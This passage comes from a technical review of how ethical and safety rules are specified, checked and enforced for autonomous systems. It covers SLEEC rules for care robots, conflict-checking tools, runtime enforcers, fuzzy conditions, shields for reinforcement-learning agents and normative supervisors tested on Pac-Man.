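Even R1 has a gap, because the robot postpones the reminder if the user is busy, but none of these three rules requires it to deliver the reminder later.

Rules can also cover changes in the system itself. One rule in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) requires a system that has just adapted its behaviour to explain the change within two minutes.

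### What "unless" commits the robot to

Troquard and colleagues discuss the word "unless" at length because people infer more from it than it strictly means. "The robot opens the curtains unless the resident is undressed" means only that the robot opens the curtains if the resident is dressed. Most listeners also infer that the curtains stay closed if the resident is undressed, but a speaker could add "and if the resident is undressed, it depends how distressed they are" without contradiction.

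*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule under which a robot opens the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is under-dressed. The exception removes the duty to open the curtains but does not forbid opening them, so a robot that opens them on an under-dressed user still obeys the rule. To rule this out, the prohibition must be written explicitly.

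The longer form, "unless … in which case …", gives every exception its own response. Suppose a rule has a trigger $C_0$ with response $O_0$, followed by exceptions $C_1, \dots, C_n$ with responses $O_1, \dots, O_n$. Troquard and colleagues translate it into one formula for each response:

$$(C_0 \wedge \dots \wedge C_i \wedge \neg C_{i+1}) \rightarrow O_i \quad \text{for } i < n, \qquad\quad (C_0 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n) \rightarrow O_n$$

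For the curtains, let $a$ mean that the resident asks, $u$ that the resident is undressed and $h$ that the resident is highly distressed:

$$a \wedge \neg u \rightarrow \mathit{open} \qquad a \wedge u \wedge \neg h \rightarrow \mathit{keep\ closed} \wedge \mathit{explain} \qquad a \wedge u \wedge h \rightarrow \mathit{open}$$

The translation uses ordinary logic, so designers don't need deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. Deciding whether a set of rules implies an obligation is still co-NP-complete, as is the do-no-harm test for plans.

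In this translation, an exception applies only if every condition before it is also true. This is harmless in the curtain rule, because the robot opens the curtains anyway for a distressed resident who is dressed. It matters much more in some of the rules for the rehabilitation robot described below.

### A fall and a fire

ALMI's rules about smoke and falls are both sensible, but the robot can't always obey both. Suppose the user falls, is conscious, and refuses help. A minute later the smoke alarm sounds:

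| Minutes after the fall | What happens | Smoke rule (R2) | Original fall rule (R3) | Repaired fall rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User falls and refuses help | Not triggered | Calling forbidden | Calling forbidden |
| 1 | Smoke alarm sounds | Call due by minute 3 | Calling forbidden | Ban ends |
| 3 | Deadline for the smoke rule | Broken if the robot hasn't called | Calling forbidden | Calling allowed |
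| 4 | Original ban ends | Too late | Calling allowed | Calling allowed |

The original rules require the robot to call by minute 3 but forbid it from calling before minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute.

Their paper is inconsistent about the original length of the ban. Its table of rules gives four minutes, as above, while its description of the repair gives three. The conflict exists either way. If the alarm sounds $a$ minutes after the fall, the robot must call between minutes $a$ and $a + 2$. A ban lasting $P$ minutes covers that whole period if

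$$a + 2 \le P$$

With a four-minute ban, an alarm in the first two minutes causes a conflict. With a three-minute ban, only an alarm in the first minute causes one. With a one-minute ban, no alarm causes a conflict, because the robot always has at least a minute left to call. The paper also states that the conflict arises when the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is too broad for either version. If the alarm sounds at minute 3 and the ban lasts until minute 4, the robot can still call between minutes 4 and 5.

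The fall rule has another fault, unrelated to smoke. An unconscious person can't assent, so the exception applies and the robot is forbidden to call for help during the four minutes when help is most urgent. Once the ban ends, the robot may call, but the rule no longer requires it to.

To fix this, Calinescu and colleagues add a measure for whether the user is responsive, and apply the ban only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then check for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect a reply. If the network mistakes a groan for a reply, the ban applies again. The ban now lasts only a minute, but the robot still has no duty to call when it ends.

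The shorter ban also gives less protection to people who do want to refuse help, because after one minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against their wishes. In a fire, the robot may still have to wait up to a minute because of a refusal that had nothing to do with the fire. An exception for smoke alarms would address the conflict more directly. Calinescu and colleagues give smoke alarms this priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules in operation, but their repaired rule doesn't contain it. If engineers built the priority into the robot without adding it to the written rule, the robot would follow a different rule from the one the software had checked.

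### Checking rules in pairs

The conflict between smoke and falls involves only two rules, so software can find it by comparing rules in pairs. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) gives each rule a meaning in a timed process algebra. A process algebra describes a system as processes that take part in shared events, and a shared event can happen only if every process involved allows it. The timed version adds an event called *tock*, which marks the passing of one unit of time.

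A model checker compares the smoke rule with the original fall rule by exploring the two processes running in parallel. Two minutes after the alarm, the smoke rule allows no further *tock* until the call happens, but the fall rule does not allow the call. No event can then occur, and the model checker reports this deadlock as a conflict.

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, which runs these checks automatically. It compares only rules that share events or measures, because other rules cannot directly interfere with each other. It also checks for redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

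Some faults involve more than two rules. Feng and colleagues give this example for a dressing robot:

- If a dressed user asks, open the curtains within 30 minutes.
- If a dressed user asks, signal at once that the curtains will open.
- After the signal, open the curtains within 20 minutes.

The first rule is redundant, because a robot that obeys the other two always opens the curtains in time. Neither of those two rules guarantees this alone, so comparing the rules two at a time would miss the redundancy. If the last deadline were 40 minutes, the first rule would be needed.

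### Checking the whole rulebook

Feng and colleagues therefore turn the whole rulebook into one logical formula about events and the times at which they happen. A satisfiability checker then looks for a run that obeys every rule. Write $L(R)$ for the set of all runs that obey the rulebook $R$. Several kinds of fault then become questions about whether a set of runs is empty:

| Fault | What it means | Test |
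|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | No run breaks rule $r$ while obeying all the others | $L(R \setminus r) \cap \overline{L(r)} = \emptyset$ |
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering rule $r$ always leads to a violation | $L(R) \cap T_r = \emptyset$ |
| Over-restriction | The robot can't do something it is meant to do | $L(R) \cap L(p) = \emptyset$ |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something bad | $L(R) \cap L(c) \ne \emptyset$ |

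Here $T_r$ is the set of runs in which rule $r$ is triggered, $p$ describes a purpose of the robot, and $c$ describes a concern, meaning something the robot should never do. The ban on calling help for an unconscious person is a case of over-restriction. The short curtain rule becomes insufficient once someone lists "curtains open while the user is under-dressed" as a concern.

Rules that look unrelated can also cause over-restriction. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its purpose includes staying with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes, no run can satisfy both the rules and the purpose.

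The smoke and fall rules pass the test for vacuous conflict, since on most days the robot can obey either one. Their conflict is *situational*, which means it arises only in some circumstances. To detect such a conflict, the checker must find a partial run that has broken no rule but whose every continuation breaks one. Feng and colleagues simplify this search by looking for a required action that is banned throughout its time window, as in the calculation for the fall and the fire. Any conflict found this way is real, but the method misses some indirect ones.

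A report saying only that a formula has no solution would be useless to a lawyer or a nurse, so the software traces the checker's proof back to the rules and highlights the words responsible for the result. If the conflict is situational, the software also shows a short sequence of events that leads to it. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a version of the tool that lets people write and check rules in one place, and reports a preliminary study with eight of its intended users.

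### What the checks found in nine systems

Feng and colleagues tried the checks on 233 rules for nine systems, from care robots to a drone that treats diseased trees. The rule writers included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, and each team had already reviewed its rules by hand. The software took less than a minute per system and found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 insufficiencies that the teams accepted as genuine. It found three situational conflicts and one insufficiency in ALMI's full rulebook of 39 rules, even though the study lists ALMI as already deployed.

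The conflicts were easy to overlook because each arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 measures had particular values. The insufficiencies needed more discussion, because the teams had to decide whether the behaviour was bad at all. One team debated whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors monitoring their health. In total, the teams rejected six reported insufficiencies as spurious.

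The rule writers co-authored the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method. The study had no comparison group working without the tool. However, the conflicts follow logically from the rules, so they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the software. The search for insufficiency is weaker because the checker can only test concerns that somebody has written down, so it would not warn a team about the curtains if they had never thought about under-dressed users.

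### Checking a design against the rules

If engineers describe the robot's design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, SLEEC-TK can also use the same model checker to check whether the design follows the rules.

The comparison treats measures differently from actions. A rule that applies above a certain temperature does not require the robot to have a thermometer, because the robot might get the temperature from elsewhere. The check tests whether the robot responds correctly, and engineers can choose how it obtains the information.

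Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with a version of ALMI whose engineers have mistakenly given priority to finishing the current task. The model checker finds this run, in which each *tock* represents a minute:

| *Tocks* since the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | Robot tells the user it is mealtime and starts fetching ingredients |
| 0 | User falls |
| 3 | Robot abandons fetching the ingredients |
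| 5 | User assents, and robot calls emergency support |

The user assents, so the exception doesn't apply and the robot has four minutes to call. It calls after five, having spent three minutes on the pasta and two between abandoning that task and making the call. If it dropped the ingredients one *tock* sooner, it would just meet the deadline, but a safer design would drop them immediately.

A person reading the design might miss the problem because each step is reasonable and the robot does call for help, but the steps take too long in total. The result of the check therefore depends on the durations in the model. If the real robot takes three minutes to put down a pan and reach the user, a design that passes the check could still break the rule at home. Generating the robot's code from the verified model reduces the risk of programming errors, but it doesn't ensure that the robot moves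 as fast as the model assumes.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

To make a robot call for help in time, a monitor must be able to start actions as well as halt them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer that can do both. The example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals at a rehabilitation centre and receives health data from their smartwatches. Nine rules cover matters such as closing the door for privacy, sharing medical data, and waking a patient for a meal.

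The enforcer is a loop around the robot's own software:

1. A monitor collects readings from the robot and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention. A room temperature of 26 degrees or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rules and obtains a list of obligations, such as "alert the nurse".
3. An executor translates each obligation into tasks. The robot's own task manager carries them out, and they take precedence over whatever it had planned.

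The rules are written as an abstract state machine, a program of "if condition, then update" instructions that all run simultaneously in each step. Designers can test this program before using it and add statements that must always hold, for example, that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. They can also replace the whole set of rules while the robot is running, without changing its other software.

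One of the rules applies during training, when the patient is not exercising. Its obligation depends on three further conditions:

| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem from the exercise? | Robot's obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Show the next exercise after a minute's rest |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient on screen how to continue |
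| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

If a patient stops after six of ten repetitions, the robot encourages them. If that doesn't work, it asks whether they would like a longer rest or some water. If the patient has also developed knee pain, the robot ends the session and alerts the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues say the last exception takes priority over the others. In their program, as in Troquard and colleagues' translation, it does so only if all the earlier conditions are also true. If the patient completes all ten repetitions and then reports the pain, the first row applies and the robot shows the next exercise. If the patient stops at six because of the pain, the robot begins with encouragement.

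De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately so that the robot would distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem before interrupting a session. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. These are fair reasons to encourage a patient who seems bored, but they don't explain why a patient who finishes the set and is hurt should get another exercise.

The mealtime rule has the same structure. It alerts the nurse to a risk of low blood sugar only if the patient is in the dreaming stage of sleep. If a patient at risk is awake, the rule only reminds them to eat.

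Calinescu and colleagues describe the language differently: the last exception that is true decides the response, apparently whether or not the earlier ones are true. On that reading, the robot would alert the nurse to both injured patients. The difference also affects a firefighting drone in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case it has no obligation. If it is 40 degrees and nobody is nearby, the program makes the drone sound the alarm, but on Calinescu and colleagues' reading the drone has no obligation. A team that checked its rules with one tool and ran them with another would need to make sure both treated "unless" the same way.

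### What the tests measured

To test the rehabilitation robot's enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random conditions and worked out the correct obligations for each. The system matched all 750, which is good evidence that the program executes the rules faithfully. But the expected answers were based on the same interpretation of "unless" as the program, so showing the next exercise to an injured patient who had completed every repetition would have counted as correct.

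The enforcer also responds quickly, with obligations arriving an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed (range 63 to 104). Running the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of that, and handling and sending messages probably took most of the rest. The test used a small wheeled robot in place of the humanoid, with simulated sensing and actions. The robot communicated over Wi-Fi with a workstation that ran the enforcer.

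The group then measured how the delay grew with the size of the rulebook by running 50 tests on each of 110 artificial rulebooks, which had 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. The time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. For about half of the rulebooks, it stayed below 300 milliseconds. A rulebook with 40 rules of two clauses each, about the size of the largest one the group found in earlier work, took 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a care robot, which can usually wait a third of a second before speaking to a patient.

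De Sanctis and colleagues also tested the training rule on a real humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked the user how to continue when the rule required it. This prototype does not yet apply time limits, so it could not enforce the minute's rest or a deadline for calling help. The fault that the model checker found in ALMI's design also involved timing.

None of these tests shows that the nine rules are complete or right. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the robot's possible states into those that respect ethics, those that need correction and those that cannot be corrected. They count a state as respecting ethics if it triggers no rule, which assumes that the rulebook covers everything relevant. When the enforcer returns the robot to such a state, it has therefore succeeded only by the rulebook's standard. The group acknowledges that if a rule is missing, the robot could behave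 unethically with nothing to correct it.

### Who reviewed the rules

The group looked for such gaps by interviewing four academics in computing-related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules. The interviewers asked about each rule's correctness, the principles behind it and its labels, and then whether any rules were missing. They revised the rulebook between interviews.

The experts considered most of the rules correct but made useful changes. One proposed a new rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness while exercising, unless they have said they prefer to exercise in silence. Others helped rework the rule about starting a session, so the robot now asks permission to leave the door open if a patient wants it closed for privacy but the room is too warm.

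The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data from someone without permission to see it. Two thought the rule protected the patient's autonomy, while another thought it simply reflected the law. The group adopted the legal explanation. The robot behaves the same way under either explanation, but the reason could matter if the law changed or if somebody had to decide a case the rule doesn't cover.

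The four reviewers interviewed were a narrow group, since they all already work with this kind of rule and none was a patient or nurse. A nurse might have asked what happens to a patient who finishes the exercises in pain, and patients might have objected to a robot that explains their diet while they are asking for food.

More reviewers would not settle every question. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they list how to decide when a rulebook is sufficient as an open problem. They also note that a user's cultural or personal preferences may be unknown until the robot arrives.

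### Conditions without a sharp boundary

To follow even a good rule, a robot must decide whether the rule's conditions are true, and many conditions are matters of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) ask what counts as "undressed" or "highly distressed" in the curtain rule. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with a sequence of "if", "else if" and "else", which they consider clearer for a machine.

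In their example, the user gives each type of clothing a value for how dressed it makes them feel. A top is worth 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, and a dress 1. The user counts as dressed once the total reaches 0.8. The robot may therefore open the curtains for someone in a T-shirt and trousers, who scores $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$, but not for someone in only a hat and one sock, who scores 0.23. Users could choose different values to suit their habits, so the same rule could work across cultures.

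The method makes the judgement adjustable, but the robot still reaches a yes-or-no answer, so somebody has to choose the threshold. That is reasonable for clothing, since users can decide how much they want to wear in front of an open window. A threshold for distress is harder to choose, because Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate, and a frightened resident may have the same pulse as one who has just exercised.

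## Learning agents kept within rules by a shield

Unlike the care robots, which ran programs written by people, an agent that learns by trial and error tries actions nobody chose for it, and some of them may be dangerous. A shield is a check that restricts such an agent to safe actions from the first step of training.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, observes what happens, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, which is its rule for picking an action in each state, to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Early in training, the agent picks many actions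 at random to find out what they do. Designers can penalize crashes, but the agent receives the penalty only after it crashes.

### Planning ahead with a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training starts. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The specification is

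$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{level}>0)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(\mathit{level}<100)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{open}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{close})\rightarrow(\mathsf{XX}\,\mathit{close}\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,\mathit{close})\big)$$

together with a mirror image of the last part for opening. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

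The construction has four steps:

1. Software translates the specification into an automaton that records, for example, how long ago the valve last moved.
2. Engineers write an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes how the water level can change. It has to allow everything the real tank can do, but it needs no probabilities and leaves out the heater.
3. The software combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the system then picks an action. The system loses if the specification is ever violated.
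4. The software computes the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the system can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does.

To find $W$, the software starts with all the safe states, $W_0$, and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can force a way out:

$$W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i \mid \text{for every observation } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_i\}$$

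where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows $g$. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining states are $W$. The shield then allows an action exactly when it leads to a state in $W$. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

Here is a short run in which the valve has been closed for a while and, once it opens, the tank fills as fast as the abstraction allows:

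| Second | Level | Agent's choice | Shield's output | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | open | close | Level could go to 96, 98, then 100 |
| 2 | 93 | open | open | Level can reach 99 at most in three seconds |
| 3 | 95 | close | open | Valve has been open for only one second |
| 4 | 97 | open | open | Level can reach 99 at most |
| 5 | 99 | open | close | Another second could overflow the tank |

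A check that looked only one second ahead would have allowed the valve to open at 94 litres. The overflow would come two seconds later, while the rule about wear still kept the valve open. The shield also prevents the agent from closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could empty it.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

The shield in the table corrects the agent's choice, which Alshiekh and colleagues call post-posed shielding. Their alternative, preemptive shielding, gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the agent in effect trains in a world without unsafe actions.

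Correction also works on an agent that has finished training, and the agent doesn't have to know about the shield. During training, though, designers must decide what the agent learns from an action it chose but didn't perform. They can penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. Either way, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

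The substitute is an arbitrary safe action, which may be a poor one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The agent can then learn from several actions in a single step.

Shields were tested on four tasks. In a simulated car learning to drive round a block, the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change its score. In a water tank task, agents with and without a shield all found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

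The fourth task used a robot in a small grid world, and the results depended on how the shield and penalties were set up. In one of the two grids, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for rejected ones found the shortest route. In the other, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score.

### A guarantee about the abstraction

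Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never violates the specification, whatever its learning algorithm does, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out in some environment that fits the abstraction. A vaguer abstraction fits more environments, so it makes the shield more restrictive.

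Both results assume that the real environment fits the abstraction. If a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, a valve opened at 93 litres takes the level to 96, 99 and then 102, and the tank overflows even though the shield works as designed. The construction also counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system, so the shield no longer needs to block anything once it registers such behaviour. Engineers would be wise to treat behaviour outside the abstraction as an alarm, as Leucker and Schallhart suggested for violations of the assumptions behind any proof.

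The experiments could not show how often this happens, because the grid-world abstractions were exact and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model, but they argue that any method needs one to determine which actions are unsafe in which states.

### Shields for risks that never reach zero

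A shield of this kind treats a one-in-a-million danger like a certain one. In a busy warehouse, where other vehicles might do almost anything, it could block nearly every action, or there might be no winning region at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available. Let $\mathrm{val}_s(a)$ be the probability of an accident after action $a$ in state $s$, assuming the safest possible choices from then on. The shield allows $a$ if

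$$\delta\cdot \mathrm{val}_s(a)\;\le\;\min_{a'}\mathrm{val}_s(a')$$

where the designer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest carries a 2 percent risk, the limit is 4 percent, and if the safest carries 20 percent, the limit is 40. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and at $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing.

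A relative limit always allows at least one action, whereas a fixed limit of 5 percent would block every action in a state where the safest one has a 20 percent risk. But if one action has no risk, the relative limit blocks every action with any risk, unless $\delta$ is 0.

A higher threshold $\delta$ makes the next few steps safer but leaves the agent less freedom to explore. A strict shield can keep an agent so far from danger that it never finishes its task. Jansen and colleagues lower $\delta$ when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes.

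They tried this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They first estimated from observation how the ghosts move, then used a model checker to compute the probability of getting caught within ten steps. The dots don't affect that probability, and leaving them out cut the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The software then examined only the part of the model within reach of each decision. For the largest maze, this took about six hours on one processor core. Over 300 training games in each maze, the agents did as follows:

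| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep Pac-Man from getting surrounded. But over a longer horizon, errors in the model of the ghosts accumulate, and the probability of eventually getting caught is often close to 1. In a simulated warehouse, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the crowded exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 percent.

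### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to an accident with high probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields do not guarantee any limit on the overall risk. In one of their models, a robot's last step carries an unavoidable 10 percent risk of a crash, and each of two optional shortcuts before it carries another 10 percent. The overall limit is 20 percent. Taking the first shortcut raises the risk from 10 to 19 percent, which is less than double, so a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows it. The second shortcut raises the remaining risk by the same amount, so the shield allows that too. If the robot takes both, its total risk is $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1$ percent.

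A shield can fix this by tracking how much risk the robot has already taken. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield gives the robot a risk budget, here the 10 percentage points between the unavoidable risk and the limit. The first shortcut uses 9 points. The robot reaches the second in 90 percent of runs, so taking it would use another 8.1 points and exceed the budget. The shield therefore blocks it.

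Even a shield with a perfect memory can't always enforce a limit on risk without interfering with acceptable policies. Suppose chance sends a robot into corridor A or corridor B with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut on which the robot is certain to crash, and the designers accept a crash in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in A, the shield can't observe what it would have done in B. If the shield blocks the shortcut in either corridor, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it blocks neither, it allows the policy that always crashes. Heck and colleagues prove more generally that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments allow no shield that both enforces the limit and leaves every acceptable policy alone. Schneider's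 halting monitors had the same weakness, since they too observe one run at a time.

The optimistic shield allows both shortcuts, so it can fail here. A "pessimistic" version assumes the worst about the other corridor and blocks both shortcuts. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

Heck and colleagues' best compromise is a shield that starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds permissions one at a time, recalculating the worst case after each. It can grant the shortcut in A, which brings the worst case to 50 percent, but must then refuse the one in B. The behaviour the agent can keep therefore depends on the order in which requests arrive. The shield can collect requests while the agent runs, but it may add permissions only between runs. If it updated during a run, it would grant A's shortcut in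 runs through A and B's in runs through B, and so allow both. In their experiments, these shields allowed significantly more than the alternatives that enforce the limit, but they must store many past situations.

The proof still assumes that the designers know every probability in the model. Two other papers relax that assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled data to estimate each probability as a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and builds a shield that covers all values in these ranges. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and switches to it when the agent's own choice looks too risky. One version estimates the danger of each action directly, without learning a model of the environment. These guarantees hold with high confidence or once learning has converged, so they are weaker than the original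 shield's guarantee of no violations from the first step.

### From safety to norms

Shields enforce requirements that can be written as a set of states to avoid, but social and legal norms have exceptions, conflict with one another, and use abstract terms. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) adds a reasoner for such norms to the decision loop of a trained agent.

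The reasoner uses deontic logic, in which $\mathsf{O}\,p$ means "it is obligatory that $p$". An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, $\mathsf{O}\,\neg p$, and permitted if it isn't forbidden, $\neg\mathsf{O}\,\neg p$. Unlike "always" in temporal logic, $\mathsf{O}\,p$ can be true while $p$ is false, because people and machines don't always do what they ought to.

The rules are also defeasible, meaning they hold unless something overrides them, as in "birds usually fly". This is similar to the role of "unless" in the care robots' rules. The reasoner concludes $\mathsf{O}\,p$ if a rule for $p$ applies and every rule for the opposite either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger rule for $p$. Designers can therefore add an exception as a new, higher-priority rule without changing the old one.

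The test case was a "vegan" Pac-Man. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared, and he can then eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor's only norm forbids this:

$$\Rightarrow_{\mathsf{O}} \neg\mathit{eat}(\mathit{pacman},\mathit{ghost})$$

Pac-Man's only actions are north, south, east, west and stop, so "counts as" rules define when one of these amounts to eating a ghost. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and is at most one cell away from the cell to the north. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,4), directly north. The supervisor forbids moving north and also stopping, since the ghost could step onto Pac-Man's cell. The cells to the east, west and south are two steps from the ghost, so the supervisor allows those moves. The trained policy then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

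More abstract duties need more such rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a follow-up that also used the supervisor during training, gave Pac-Man a duty of benevolence and a rule that eating a person is not benevolent.

### The lesser evil

Sometimes no action complies with the norms, as when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then treats each action in turn as obligatory and reruns the reasoner. It scores each action by the number of norms that still apply minus the number that the assumed obligation defeats, and keeps the actions with the highest score. If several tie, the policy chooses among them.

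This is quick to compute, but every norm has the same weight in the score. An action that breaks one serious norm therefore scores better than one that breaks two trivial norms, which could never happen under the uncrewed aircraft's ranking.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games for each of six combinations of policy and norms. The "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ones. The "vegetarian" norm forbids eating the blue ghost but no other ghost.

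| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Hungry | None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Safe | Vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian, plus danger zones | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

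The supervisor almost entirely stopped Pac-Man from eating forbidden ghosts, without reducing the share of games won. The violation counts of zero come from 100 games and are not guarantees. A vegan Pac-Man can still get caught between two scared ghosts and have to eat one, and the group describes such violations as somewhat regular in its own analysis.

The supervisor logs every violation, and the logs for the vegetarian game indicated two causes. Either Pac-Man got cornered, or he ate a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same move. In the second case, the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the norm did not apply. The researchers identified four risky places in the maze and added a norm against entering them when a ghost is near. With this norm, there were no violations and the score was slightly lower (last row of the table).

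The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it needs the norm added by hand to keep the agent out of states where every option is bad. A shield's winning region does this automatically. But changing the supervisor's norms takes only a new rule, with no retraining, and a person can trace which rules excluded a move.

### Duties that follow a broken duty

Some norms apply only after someone has broken another norm. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. In a standard example, used in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), residents must not have a dog, but anyone who has one must put up a fence. Laws contain many such duties. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act. High-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, and a provider whose system doesn't must take corrective action.

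Ordinary temporal logic handles these badly. With $d$ for "there is a dog" and $f$ for "there is a fence", the obvious translation is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg d\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(d\rightarrow f)$$

If there is never a dog, the second part is automatically true. If there is ever a dog, the first part is false, which makes the whole formula false with or without a fence. The formula is therefore equivalent to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg d$ and no longer expresses the duty to build a fence. A shield built from it would try to prevent the dog. If a dog appeared anyway, the formula would remain false whatever happened next, so the shield would have no basis for preferring a run with a fence. Dropping the first part would keep the duty to build a fence but make the dog permissible.

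Standard deontic logic has a similar problem, because it defines an obligation as something true in every ideal world, and no ideal world contains a dog. The designer needs at least three levels: no dog is best, a dog with a fence is worse, and a dog without a fence is worst.

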